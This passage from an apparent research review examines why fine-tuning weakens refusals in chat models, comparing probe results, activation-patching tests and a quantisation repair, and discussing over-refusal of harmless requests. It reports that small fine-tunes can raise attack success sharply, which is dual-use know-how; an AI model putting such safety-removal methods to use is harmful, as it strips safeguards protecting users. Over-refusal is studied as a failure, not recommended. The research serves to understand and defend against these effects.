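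Token position may explain some of the rest. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* also tested an average over the request's tokens and found retention between 0.90 and 1.02, so averaging alone causes only a small loss. The loss would be larger if the average also included the template tokens after the request, and Tan and colleagues don't specify whether theirs did.

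The choice of layers explains little of the disagreement, because Tan and colleagues saw a decline in most layers, while retention at the end of the request stayed near 1 at every depth. Harmful training data are a more plausible cause, but they are not sufficient on their own. The ranking largely survived when Lee and colleagues trained only on harmful examples, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal withstood fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant replies. The length of training might also matter, since Tan and colleagues trained for ten passes over their data, while the LoRA models in the 138-model study saw only 1,600 examples each. Applying a fixed probe to Tan and colleagues' models at both tokens would show how much of the disagreement remains when the measurements match.

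Their own results also suggest that a model can refuse harmful requests without fully separating their activations from those of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on clean data, the harmful and harmless clusters already overlapped somewhat in the plots, yet the harmful score was only 3.07.

Tan and colleagues' other measure agrees well with the rest of the evidence. They converted activations from intermediate layers directly into text and counted refusals. In the original model, activations from about layer 20 onwards produced refusals for nearly all harmful prompts. After fine-tuning with harmful data, activations produced refusals for fewer than 20% of these prompts, even at layer 30. The refusal count measures how readily an activation turns into a refusal, which activations at the end of the template also track.

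### Which results show causes

A probe shows what an outside classifier can extract from an activation, but the network may never use that information. For example, probes could detect the length of a request at the end of the template with an AUROC of about 0.9, but that doesn't mean the models refuse requests because of their length. The 138-model study therefore makes no causal claim about either token.

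In the runs from that study that ended with weakened refusals, retention at the end of the template fell before most of the rise in harmful compliance. After 25 of the 200 training steps, retention had fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. The drop in retention could be a cause of the weakened refusals, or it could be an early symptom of something else that also weakens them.

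Tests that change activations directly are more informative. Lee and colleagues ran an original chat model and its harmfully trained version on the same text, and copied the original's activations at one layer into the trained version. This restored refusals when the copying was done from a middle or late layer onwards, depending on the model, even though the layers above kept their altered weights. Copying activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusals. The later layers could therefore still produce refusals if they received the right input. The trained model's own activations mostly still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but they no longer caused those layers to produce refusals.

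The copied activations differed from the trained model's in every direction, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, restoring only the refusal direction brought back few refusals. Summarizing the whole swap with one direction worked on OLMo-2-13B but recovered little of its effect on Llama or Yi-1.5-9B.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran a similar test on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%. They measured the gap between the scores of the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliant word at the start of the reply. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of this gap, and they conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause. The result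 doesn't establish this, because only a rescaling and the output matrix come after the final layer, so copying its activation transfers nearly the whole decision regardless of where in the network the decision changed.

Guo and colleagues also found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and that starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut it from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge of harm, since an apology teaches it nothing about harm. This fits the probe results, but a model made to start with an apology may also refuse harmless requests. The tests of general ability used multiple-choice or yes/no questions and did not measure over-refusal, so we can't tell from them whether the repaired models refused only harmful requests.

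When Weng and colleagues altered the attention updates in earlier layers, the final score for refusal words changed. Resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of that change. This supports the idea that attention first brings in information about harm, and later MLPs then turn it into refusal.

Moving activations along a harmfulness signal made the chat models studied by Zhao and colleagues refuse harmless requests. In the models from the HARC section, which had no refusal mechanism, it left replies mostly harmful. The chat models may have refused because they had already learned to refuse what they represented as harmful.

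Tan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to restore refusals by restoring separation. They quantised the fine-tuned model, storing its numbers with fewer bits, and adjusted the quantisation settings using two losses. One pushed activations on harmful prompts further to the harmful side of a probe trained on the original model, and the other kept outputs on harmless prompts close to their previous values. The harmful score fell from 40.38 to 7.88. But the first loss acted on activations averaged over tokens in every layer, so it could have changed the activations just before the reply or the late layers that produce refusal words. The experiment shows that pushing harmful activations throughout a network can bring refusals back, but it doesn't show that increasing the distance only at the end of the request would do so.

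Tan and colleagues also give an example of the damage that Ham and colleagues warned about. When they used only harmful prompts, which removed the retain term, the harmful score fell sharply and the model wrote incoherent text. They attribute the low score to this breakdown rather than to a gain in safety.

### Where a separation penalty could help

If a model already separates plain harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.999 at the token that ends the request, a penalty that increases the distance between them there can't make them much easier to tell apart. The models that complied most had also lost none of that distance. The Ref-Teacher's penalty acts at this token, so the teacher's refusals probably come mainly from the written refusals in its training data. The penalty may still make the teacher a better filter.

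The end of the template is a more promising target for changing behaviour, because separation there weakens along with refusal. HARC already applies a penalty there, but such a penalty could fail if later layers don't respond to the change it makes. Cross-entropy on refusals avoids this problem because it acts on the output, so it trains whichever layers the model needs to refuse once it has recognised harm.

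Borderline requests leave more room for improvement at both tokens. In the original chat models of the 138-model study, the probe at the end of the template flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. This suggests that over-refusal arises partly between the two tokens, after the model has represented the request as fairly harmless. But the request probe also flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, so it flagged few harmless requests partly because its threshold didn't suit the new data. Weng and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests already had higher harmfulness scores than harmless requests the models answered, which suggests that the models also have trouble recognizing these requests as harmless. Training with closely matched harmful and harmless examples could help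 models distinguish such requests from harmful ones, whereas a larger penalty on easy examples would mostly widen a gap that the model already has.
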